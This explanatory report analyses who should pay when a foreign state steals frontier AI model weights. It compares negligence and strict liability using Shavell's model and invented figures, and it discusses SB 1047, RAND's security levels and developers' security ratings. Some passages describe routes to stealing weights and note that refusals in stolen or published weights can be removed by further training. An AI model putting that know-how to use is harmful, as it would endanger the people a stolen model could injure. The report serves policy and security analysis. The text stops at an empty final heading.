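# Liability for stolen AI model weights when security cannot stop a state attacker

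## Stolen model weights and the rules on who pays

Liability for stolen AI model weights concerns cases where a foreign state steals a "frontier" model, one of the most capable AI models in the world, and the stolen copy harms people who never dealt with the company that trained it. If those people sue, whether the company should have to pay them is partly a legal question and partly an economic one, because a rule about who pays after a theft also gives companies reasons to behave differently beforehand.

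### What the thief takes

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values by adjusting them repeatedly against huge quantities of data. RAND, a US research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they are the product of its spending on data, computing power and research. They are stored as portable files. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites a press account of OpenAI representatives bringing the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

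Most frontier developers keep their model weights private. Customers send requests through a website or programming interface, and the model runs on computers the developer controls and returns only the answer. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, reserve risky features for customers whose identity it has checked, and replace a model when it finds a flaw. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is in the weights themselves.

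A thief who copies the files escapes nearly all of this. The thief runs the copy on their own machines, where the developer can't see requests or close accounts. The model's trained refusals offer little more protection. Ramakrishnan, discussing developers who publish their weights, writes that anyone with a little technical skill can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes the safeguards on published models as "effectively meaningless". Theft differs from publication because stolen weights go to a single holder, who may guard them closely, rather than to everyone, but the developer loses the same control in both cases.

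The developer also cannot get the weights back. It cannot delete files in another state's data centre, and patching its own copy does not change the stolen one. The stolen copy may become more dangerous with time. As Ramakrishnan notes, a small amount of further training or some added software can significantly improve a model's performance on a task, and the most effective ways of drawing out its abilities may be discovered only after release. A developer may therefore have underestimated what the stolen model can do, even if it tested the model carefully before the theft.

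Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer whose weights are stolen still has its model, customers and revenue. It loses exclusivity, which can be a serious commercial blow if the thief passes the weights to a rival. But the worst harm falls on people outside the company. If the thief uses the model to shut down a hospital network or speed up work on a biological weapon, the people killed had no contract with the developer and no chance to demand better security. A developer that protects its weights purely out of self-interest will spend no more than the value of what it stands to lose itself, and it won't count the harm to outsiders unless the law makes it do so.

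### Where the loss can rest

In principle the thief should pay, but foreign states have broad immunity in other countries' courts and little reason to pay voluntarily. The loss therefore falls in one of three places.

The loss can stay with the injured, which is the default when nobody else has a duty to pay, and they or their insurers absorb it. The law can instead move the loss to the developer by letting the injured sue for damages. Or the home government can take it on and spread it over taxpayers through a compensation scheme. Ramakrishnan thinks there is a case for public compensation of people injured by AI, but he sees no good reason to run it through lawsuits and is unsure that it should be limited to AI. He would leave so large a change to legislatures.

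Making the developer pay for the harm compensates the people injured and gives the developer a reason to prevent such harm. The strength of that incentive depends on the liability rule.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a dead tree has a one in a hundred chance of falling on the neighbour's $20,000 car this year, the expected harm is $200. Suppose, as an invented example, that the theft of a model's weights would cause $100bn of harm, and that there is a 10% chance each year that a top-tier state attacker steals them. The expected harm from that attacker is then $10bn a year. A top-tier state attacker here means one of the most capable states running an operation it ranks among its highest priorities.

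Due care means the precautions that a court requires. Economists define it more precisely as the precautions that cost less than the expected harm they prevent. A supermarket has to mop up spilled oil, because a few minutes of work removes a fair chance of a broken hip, but it does not have to station an attendant in every aisle all day, even though that would prevent a few more falls.

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take due care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading her phone pays for the injury. If she was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed when the cyclist swerved out from behind a van, she pays nothing, even if the injury is just as severe.

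Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. The owner of a tiger, for example, pays for a mauling even if the cage was sound and locked. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives two standard examples, keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) adds blasting with dynamite, which tunnels and mines need and which will sometimes throw debris where nobody expected it, whatever the crew does.

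Negligence and strict liability differ over who bears residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has taken due care. If a developer takes every precaution that a court would require and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights anyway, the developer must pay for the resulting harm under strict liability, but under negligence the injured bear the loss.

### Where US law stands

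American tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, comes mostly from judges and varies by state, but every state imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this duty already covers how AI developers store their systems, as well as how they build and release them. Courts treat breaking a safety statute or falling short of usual industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, but complying with regulations does not normally guarantee a defence. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

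Products liability, the special set of rules for defective goods, covers harm from things a defendant has sold or otherwise distributed, so it does not apply to a developer whose weights were stolen from storage. It therefore hardly matters here whether software counts as a product, which is unsettled, although a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot does. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence applies instead of products liability when an insider steals a badly protected model and uses it to kill many people, or when a foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government agency for classified testing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for AI and disagrees with Ramakrishnan about much else, agrees that products liability is limited in this way.

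Courts are wary of holding one party responsible for another's wrongdoing, but Ramakrishnan observes that they often allow victims' negligence claims when a thief takes something dangerous from the defendant and the resulting harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. He cites *United States v. Stevens*, in which the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that those who possess anthrax owe a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Public warnings from researchers and from the companies themselves make it hard for a developer to call the theft of its weights unforeseeable. Still, *Stevens* is the decision of one state's court, and it establishes only a duty. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's precautions fell short, and both of Ramakrishnan's examples assume a careless developer, not a careful one whose weights a top-tier state attacker steals anyway.

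Strict liability would make a developer pay for a theft that reasonable care could not have prevented. The most likely basis is the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which courts apply to explosives and tigers. One factor that van der Merwe and colleagues list is how far reasonable care can reduce the risk, and on that factor, storing weights that no reasonable precaution can protect from a state seems a fair candidate. But judges are slow to add to the list of such activities. The current Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes any activity in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to become more common as more developers acquire them. Courts also tend not to apply the doctrine to makers of dangerous objects once those objects have left their hands. Ramakrishnan describes this limit in terms of selling and distributing, so it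 might not cover theft, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as applying to objects that have left the maker's possession in any way. The closest case is a 2013 decision of the North Carolina Supreme Court, which Ramakrishnan also cites. It held that someone who merely possesses a legal but dangerous object is not automatically liable when a third party takes it and commits a crime with it.

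Strict liability for stolen weights is a proposal, and courts seem unlikely to adopt it on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, makes this point about AI makers generally in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026). He expects that courts will not impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, and that plaintiffs will have to prove a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Porcaro, who favours strict liability, concedes that it "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine grew up around physical injury and property damage, and many of the harms people fear from AI are financial losses or data leaks.

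Legislatures could settle who pays by statute. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties pushed to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of those systems, but this is not yet law. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, courts have largely yet to confront the liability of AI companies for systems that run out of control. The lawsuits and investigations it describes concern companies' own systems, not stolen copies.

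A claim over stolen weights would also be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the victim of an AI-assisted crime may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The developer has logs when a criminal uses a model through its interface, but not when a state runs a stolen copy. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is hard if the attacker would have broken in anyway. Courts do sometimes relax these burdens, especially when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

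The rest of this analysis sets these difficulties aside and assumes that injured parties can prove the theft, the thief's identity and that the stolen copy caused their injuries. This assumption makes liability look more effective than it would be in practice, because a developer that expects most claims to fail for lack of proof will take the threat of being sued less seriously. It is still useful because it isolates how a duty to pay would affect a developer's decisions if the duty worked as intended.

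Making a developer pay for harm done with its stolen weights would change how much it spends on security only where more security would work. Under strict liability, a developer must pay however careful it was. If no affordable precaution makes much difference against a top-tier state attacker, the developer can reduce its expected liability mainly by training fewer dangerous models or keeping them for less time. Strict liability would then act mainly as a tax on training and keeping such models, and the case for it depends on whether that tax deters anything worth deterring and whether it is fair to impose it on the victim of a theft.

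## Care and activity: what negligence and strict liability each charge for

Economists separate two decisions that determine how much harm a person causes. The care level is how much precaution the person takes while carrying on an activity, and the activity level is whether, how much and for how long the person carries it on. A driver's speed and attention are part of her care level, and the miles she drives are her activity level. An AI developer's care level is what it spends on protecting its model weights, and its activity level is how many dangerous models it trains and how long it keeps them. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that the two liability rules lead people to take the same care but choose different activity levels.

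### Shavell's model

Shavell, a Harvard economist, illustrates the point with driving. Under negligence, a careful driver deciding how far to go considers only how much he enjoys driving, so he may go out on a whim even though each extra mile slightly raises the risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he goes out only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he should expect to pay.

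*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models an injurer who carries on an activity z times and spends x on care each time. For a developer, one unit of activity could be one dangerous model kept for one year. The activity is worth b(z) to the injurer in total, and each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Each unit has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with harm h. More care lowers that probability, though each extra dollar lowers it by less. The expected harm from the activity is therefore z·p(x)·h.

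For simplicity, Shavell assumes that injurers and victims are strangers and that only injurers can affect the risk. He also assumes that injurers are "risk neutral", which means they consider a 10% chance of losing $100bn as bad as a certain loss of $10bn. Finally, he assumes that courts make no mistakes and that injurers can pay whatever they owe.

Society's net gain from the activity is its value to the injurer, less the cost of care and the expected harm:

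b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Care appears only inside the brackets, so the best level of care, x\*, is whatever makes x + p(x)h as small as possible, however much activity there is. The activity should then continue until one more unit would add no more value than it costs. If b′(z) is the value that one more unit adds, the best level of activity, z\*, satisfies:

b′(z\*) = x\* + p(x\*)h

The right-hand side is the full cost of a unit. It includes the precautions, x\*, and the residual risk, p(x\*)h.

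Under strict liability the injurer pays h whenever an accident happens, so its profit is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), which is also society's net gain. An injurer that maximises its profit therefore chooses both x\* and z\* without a court telling it either value.

Under negligence the court sets due care at x\*. An injurer that spends x\* on each unit has no further costs. If it spends less, it is liable, and each unit costs it x + p(x)h, which can't be lower than x\* + p(x\*)h because x\* is the level that minimises the sum. Spending more than x\* gains it nothing. So the injurer takes due care, exactly as it would under strict liability. But it now chooses its activity to maximise b(z) − zx\*, and it stops only when:

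b′(z) = x\*

The injurer no longer counts the residual risk, so each unit of the activity seems to cost less than it does, and the injurer does too much of it. Shavell notes that this excess matters more the larger p(x\*)h is. For a frontier model that a state could steal despite all reasonable precautions, p(x\*)h is unusually large.

Under strict liability a court has to establish only the harm, but under negligence it must also determine what due care was and what the defendant did. For stolen weights, determining due care means estimating how much each security measure would have lowered a foreign intelligence service's chance of stealing them.

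### The example in numbers

The earlier invented example shows the size of the difference once it includes criminals and the cost of security. In that example, a top-tier state attacker has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights, and the theft would cause $100bn of harm. Suppose criminals also have a 20% chance each year of stealing them. Spending $0.5bn a year on security removes the criminal threat completely, but a further $2bn lowers the state's chance only to 9.5%. For simplicity, the table adds the two chances together.

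| Yearly security spending (invented figures) | Yearly chance of theft | Expected harm | Security plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $30bn | $30bn |
| $0.5bn | 10% | $10bn | $10.5bn |
| $2.5bn | 9.5% | $9.5bn | $12bn |

The first $0.5bn of spending prevents $20bn of expected harm, so it is due care. The next $2bn prevents only $0.5bn of expected harm, so a court applying the economic standard would not find a developer negligent for not spending it. In Shavell's notation, x\* is $0.5bn and the residual risk, p(x\*)h, is $10bn a year.

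Under negligence, a careful developer spends $0.5bn on security and pays no damages if a state steals the weights. Under strict liability it spends the same $0.5bn and also expects to pay $10bn a year in damages. It still doesn't buy the further $2bn of security, because that would reduce its expected damages by only $0.5bn. In this example strict liability produces no more security than negligence does.

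The liability rule affects which models the developer builds. Suppose model A is worth $30bn to its developer in its first year and model B is worth $8bn, both before security costs and damages.

| Developer's expected gain in the first year (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before security and damages | $30bn | $8bn |
| Under negligence, after $0.5bn of security | $29.5bn | $7.5bn |
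| Under strict liability, after $0.5bn of security and $10bn of expected damages | $19.5bn | −$2.5bn |

The developer builds A under both rules but B only under negligence. It builds any model worth more than $0.5bn a year under negligence, and any model worth more than $10.5bn a year under strict liability, so the choice of rule changes its decision only for models worth between those two amounts.

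In the invented example, B is a bad project for society. Its developer gains $7.5bn, but other people bear $10bn of expected harm, for a net loss of $2.5bn. This assumes that B's total value to everyone is $8bn. A model with large benefits to people who don't pay for it could be worth building even if its developer could not cover the damages. Model A is a good project under either rule, and the choice of rule affects only who bears the $100bn if a state steals it.

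### Why the extra charge is a tax

In the invented example, a careful developer under strict liability pays $10bn per model per year and can reduce that bill substantially only by reducing its activity. A government could achieve the same result by keeping the negligence rule and taxing each dangerous model at $10bn a year. The developer would still expect to gain $19.5bn from A and lose $2.5bn on B. Shavell says in a footnote that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's level of activity could be efficient.

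The developer would pay a tax to the government every year, whereas under strict liability it would have a 10% chance each year of owing the injured $100bn in damages. Shavell assumes that injurers are risk neutral, which makes the two equivalent to the developer. A tax also needs an official to set the rate, but under strict liability the developer calculates the charge from its own estimate of the risk. If B's developer believed that a state had only a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights, its expected damages would be $2bn a year and it would build B.

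An injurer who sells a product passes the charge on to customers through the price. In Shavell's example of taxi drivers, competition forces strictly liable drivers to raise fares by the expected cost of accidents, so people take fewer taxis. Under negligence, fares leave out the harm that careful drivers still cause to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. A strictly liable AI developer would likewise try to recover the charge from its subscribers and business customers, and would build the model if they would pay enough.

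Strict liability would be more than a tax if it also led developers to add security. Shavell identifies two ways it could. One is by encouraging care that courts can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how promptly its staff investigate a minor alarm. A negligence rule can't require care that a court can't check, but a strictly liable injurer takes that care anyway because it pays for the accidents.

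The other is research into better precautions. Shavell points out that if courts don't count safety research as part of due care, firms under a negligence rule will do too little of it. The effect could be large for AI developers. Suppose, varying the invented example, that research made the further $2bn of security lower the state's chance of theft to 4%. The extra security would then prevent $6bn of expected harm, so it would become due care. A strictly liable developer would gain $4bn a year from the discovery, which gives it a reason to look for a defence against state attackers. Under negligence, a developer would lose $2bn a year, because courts would now expect it to buy the extra security and it was not paying for the harm before. It would therefore have a reason to avoid finding such a defence.

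How much strict liability acts as a tax therefore depends on what security can achieve, now or after more research. In the example, spending the further $2bn becomes due care if it lowers the state's chance of success below 8%. If the chance stays above 8%, the developer won't spend the money under either rule.

A court could instead keep negligence and demand more care than is worthwhile in itself. Shavell shows that when courts can't control the activity level, the best due care standard is usually higher than x\*, because expensive precautions discourage the activity as well as making it safer. In the invented example, this would be a poor substitute for strict liability. If a court demanded the full $2.5bn of security, B's developer would still gain $5.5bn and build it, and the extra $2bn of security would prevent only $0.5bn of harm. To stop B, the court would have to demand about $8bn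 of security a year, and A's developer would waste most of that sum meeting the same standard. The plaintiff would also have difficulty proving causation, because nineteen in twenty state thefts would have succeeded even if the developer had spent the extra $2bn.

Campaigners for strict liability tend to present it as an incentive for care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says in its summary of a model bill that strict liability gives developers a "powerful incentive" to make their models safe before release. The bill would let injured people sue frontier developers on a strict liability basis, alongside negligence and other existing claims. In Shavell's model, negligence already provides that incentive for any precaution that a court can identify and judge worth its cost. When the attacker is a top-tier state, the bill would add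 to negligence a charge on the activity itself, along with any research, and any care that courts cannot see, that the charge encouraged.

### Why the law charges for some activities and not others

Negligence is the ordinary rule even though it lets people do too much of a risky activity, partly because victims make choices too. Pedestrians decide how much to walk, and people whom the law always compensates have less reason to stay out of danger. Shavell proves that when both sides choose how much to do, no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's level of care can give both the right incentives. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, so the law has to decide whose activity matters more.

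Shavell uses this to explain why strict liability covers ultrahazardous activities and wild animals. Blasting rock and keeping tigers are distinctive activities that the law can easily single out, and they impose a significant risk. Their victims are usually going about ordinary life, which the law neither can nor should discourage.

Holding frontier model weights fits this description well. Few companies do it, and a stolen model would mostly harm people such as patients, commuters and bank customers. Some victims could protect themselves, since a hospital can update its software and a bank can train its staff. Shavell's answer in such cases is strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims who failed to take due care recover nothing. This is an economic argument for treating the storage of dangerous weights as an abnormally dangerous activity, but it would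 not remove the doctrinal obstacles.

### Whether building a model can itself be careless

The difference between the two rules depends on the assumption that due care covers precautions but not the decision to carry on the activity. Shavell thought courts had good reason to leave that decision out. They would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, because that takes much more information than judging a precaution. But he expected courts to make an exception when the right level of activity was easy to see. His example was "coming to the nuisance", a doctrine that counts against people who move next door to an existing nuisance and then complain.

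If courts did judge activity, much of the difference between negligence and strict liability would disappear. A court that knew the figures in the invented example could decide that building B was careless, since its $8bn of value doesn't cover the $10.5bn it costs society. B's developer would then expect to pay for any theft, however well it protected the weights, and would not build B. The court would have no reason to find that building A was careless, so A's developer would build it. The developers would make the same decisions as under strict liability, but A's developer would pay nothing for residual risk.

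Gabriel Weil expects courts in AI negligence cases to ask whether a company used established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to develop the system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares this to how courts treat a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. They ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further and says that when harm comes from emergent behaviour that science cannot predict or prevent, negligence "has no purchase", because a court can't point to any precaution the developer should have taken.

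Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong both conceptually and legally. Citing a 1992 article by Stephen Gilles, he argues that one can describe many risky decisions either as too much of an activity or as too little care. Releasing a model despite a large residual risk could be "too much releasing" or careless AI development, and he finds the second description more natural. Even if a court preferred the first, he says, it could still find the decision negligent, because courts sometimes rule that a person should not have carried on an activity at all.

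Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug manufacturer's duty as a continuum, from giving a warning, through giving a stronger one, to not selling the drug or withdrawing it. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that struck someone outside the ground. Lord Reid said there that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. Ramakrishnan's third source is a comment in an older Restatement that calls a risk unreasonable when it outweighs the social value of the conduct itself, or of the way the defendant carried it out.

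Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or other branches of government. He thinks this explains the driving cases. Social norms allow people to drive for pleasure, but they don't allow a company to release a system that may do something terrible on the ground that nobody could have prevented it. Juries also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of activity levels. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) if it told a jury it had released a dangerous model because the danger was impossible to remove. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the cases he found about dangerous model behaviour, the developers claimed they had taken reasonable precautions.

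These cases refute the claim that negligence can never reach the decision to carry on an activity, but they are weaker evidence about how often it does. Lord Reid's remark did not decide the case, which the cricket club won because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small. The Pennsylvania court was describing drugs too harmful for anyone to use, and few frontier models are that harmful relative to their benefits. All of these cases are compatible with Weil's earlier, more modest claim that courts tend to ask narrow questions.

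### Keeping weights that a state may steal

Ramakrishnan's reply to Weil concerns models that misbehave and developers that release their models, so only part of his argument applies to a careful developer whose weights a state steals.

Keeping weights involves many smaller decisions, such as how many sites hold a copy, how many employees can reach them, and whether a model the company no longer sells stays on a networked server. A court could easily treat any of these as a question of care, even though each also affects the amount of risky activity. The Pennsylvania court's continuum included withdrawing a drug already on the market, which is similar to deleting the weights of a model already trained. Public warnings about theft also make the danger easier to foresee than emergent behaviour.

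The argument from social norms applies poorly to stolen weights. Few people would defend releasing a model that might encourage a user's suicide, but most frontier developers keep valuable weights on private servers. Governments also use these models. A judge may hesitate to rule that a company was careless to have weights that the US government brought into one of its own nuclear laboratories, as it did with o3's. The judge could rely on the current Restatement, which says that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to manufacture a product, courts may weigh competing social concerns and decide there was no duty.

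A jury would probably react differently too. "We could not stop our product from hurting people" sounds like an admission, but most people would probably accept "we could not stop a hostile state's best hackers" as an excuse, at least from a company that had spent heavily on security. In the theft case, arguing that the harm was impossible to prevent is almost the same as arguing that the developer took reasonable precautions, because the developer can truthfully say it took every precaution worth taking.

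In the invented example, negligence would make the developer give up B only if it thought there was more than a 75% chance that a court would judge the activity itself and find it careless for keeping the weights. If that finding meant paying in full, the developer's expected damages would be $10bn a year multiplied by the chance of the finding, and B earns $7.5bn a year under negligence before any such damages. Judging by the cases so far, a developer that had taken all reasonable precautions would be unlikely to put the chance that high.

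*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposite prediction. It argues that any liability regime for frontier AI would in practice become strict liability, because intelligence is involved in everything people do and a developer could therefore foresee almost any harm. If this is right, a careful developer would pay about the same under both rules and would not build B under either. But a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness even when the harm was foreseeable. The paper also compares AI with electricity, noting that power companies pay when badly maintained lines start fires but not when a customer misuses the current. Theft from a developer's own servers is more like the fire, since it happens on equipment the developer controls. That makes a claim for careless storage more natural, but it doesn't help the plaintiff if the storage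 was as secure as it reasonably could be.

A developer's promises can also make it easier for a court to judge its activity. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards. It cites a 1932 tugboat case in which the court held a company to reasonable practice, not merely common practice. Suppose a developer promises to stop training whenever it cannot protect the weights against state attackers, but trains anyway, and a state steals the weights. The plaintiff can then point to the broken promise instead of persuading the court to decide how much AI development there should be. This gives developers a reason to make fewer such promises.

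### State hackers and California's SB 1047

California came close to settling some of these questions by statute in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which covered the most powerful models, would have required developers to put in place cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access before they started training. The protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from advanced persistent threats, which the bill defined as adversaries with great expertise and significant resources that can attack in several ways. An online essay, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called this requirement the single biggest flaw in the bill.

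Whether the criticism is fair depends on what "appropriate" means. If it means proportionate, the clause is a negligence rule. The developer in the invented example would comply by spending $0.5bn, and would not break the law if a state then stole its weights. If it means sufficient to stop the attacker, nobody could comply, and because the duty applied before training began, the clause would have banned training. That would be harsher than strict liability, which would let the developer build model A and pay for the risk. The wording fits the first reading better, since the phrase "appropriate in light of the risks" would hardly be needed in a clause that required complete protection. But a developer could reasonably worry that, after a successful attack, a court would adopt the second reading.

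Other parts of the bill did address activity. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, developers had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harms", the bill's term for catastrophes, and could not use or provide the model if they found an unreasonable risk of such harms. An earlier draft went further. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, it barred developers from training models that posed an unreasonable risk of someone using them to cause critical harm. Both provisions would have required courts to ask the question that Weil doubts they would ask on their own.

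Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the law firm Foley & Lardner reports that his concerns were about which models it covered. Even if he had signed it, its ban on using or providing an unreasonably risky model would have done little about theft by a state, because a developer could have complied by withdrawing the model from service while keeping the weights on its servers, where a state could still copy them. The earlier draft's duty not to train such a model would have prevented this by leaving no weights to steal.

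## How far spending can stop a top-tier state attacker

The invented example assumes that another $2bn of security barely lowers a top-tier state's chance of stealing the weights. The claim that strict liability acts as a tax depends on that assumption, and RAND has produced one of the most detailed public analyses of whether it is true.

### RAND's scale

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff, and asked the experts how feasible each was for different attackers. They sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a developer needs against the matching category, and each level includes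 all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Industry best practice everywhere; all copies of the weights on monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Few people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of defence |
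| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection for storage; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

An OC5 operation, as RAND defines it, can involve up to 1,000 specialists, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge. They may spend years and up to $1bn on a single target, and can use the state's existing infrastructure and legal powers. The most capable states run only a handful of operations at this level, so a developer's risk of theft depends on how much a state wants its weights as well as on how skilled the state's hackers are.

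A top-tier state attacker is hard to deter by making break-ins more expensive. Security specialists often measure a system's strength by what it would cost to break in, but RAND points out that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, because the state has already paid for reusable tools and spends little on each additional attack. The US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7bn for cyber operations in 2020. A developer that doubles its security budget may therefore add a cost that the attacker hardly notices.

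A developer may also have to close nearly all the routes to the weights before its risk falls much. Excellent protection against hacking doesn't make up for a careless supplier, and guarding the main copy well does little if someone has left a second copy on a weaker system.

The higher levels deal with this partly by stacking independent layers of defence. If each layer had an even chance of stopping an attacker, two layers would let through one attempt in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and a well-resourced state will look for a single weakness, such as a trusted employee, that gets it past several at once.

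### What SL5 would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years. RAND doubted that companies would do this work unprompted, and it expected that fully reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community.

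SL5 as the report describes it is still an engineering project, because the report left out any measure that depended on new scientific research or whose feasibility was unknown. One missing piece is a hardware device that holds the weights and answers queries without ever releasing them, like the special hardware banks already use to guard cryptographic keys.

Much of what a developer gives up for stronger security is convenience and speed. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity significantly more than the levels below it. At SL5, a developer would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and even staff with approved access could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The developer would also put security ahead of keeping the service running, so it might refuse to plug in an outside device to fix a serious fault.

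The experts disagreed about how much security was necessary. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5 their views ranged from the claim that SL3 would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. The premise that spending can't stop a top-tier state is therefore a respectable expert opinion, but it lies at one end of a wide range.

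### Where the leading developers stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. A Greek article about the report, published by newmoney, notes that the ratings judge how well the companies could resist an attack and do not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

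The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In her view, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

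The companies did not dispute the general picture. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, another Greek account, reports that Anthropic accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats and called protecting the strongest models a national security matter that needs public and private cooperation. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

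Anthropic had already published much of this in its February 2026 risk report. It said that the protections for its stronger models were meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Reducing the risk from insiders is one of the main goals of RAND's SL3, so these exclusions are consistent with a rating slightly below SL3, even if the protections would stop every attacker they are meant to stop.

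The company repeated the exclusions in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the second risk report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. That is useful evidence that security cannot stop a state attacker, but a company that expects lawsuits has reason to describe its own shortfall as the whole industry's, because courts look at common practice when they judge care. Following common practice helps a defendant but does not settle the matter, as the tugboat case of 1932 showed.

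Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, and rud.is reports three reasons. New data centres are coming online at providers with uneven security, which adds places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences. And when a developer checks its customers more strictly and makes it harder to train a rival on its model's answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. These reasons bear on a developer's level of activity as well as its care. Shavell's formula treats each unit of activity as equally risky, but a developer that expands may make every model it already holds easier to steal.

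Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. It will not commit to reaching that level alone. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

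SL4 on RAND's scale stops most of a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones. Anthropic says the required security level depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so it could be higher. But SL4, the company's most ambitious stated benchmark, is one level below the one meant for the attacker this report assumes.

These ratings also show that the premise does not yet fully describe the companies' position. In the invented example, the developer has already spent $0.5bn and removed the threat from criminals. A developer below SL3 may not yet have all of that protection. In 2024 RAND published urgent recommendations, including programmes against insider theft and fewer people with access. It thought companies could carry out most of them within about a year if they made them a priority. If a company had still not done so two years later, a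 court might well find it careless. Ordinary negligence law is enough to cover thefts that those measures would have prevented.

### Whether any spending works

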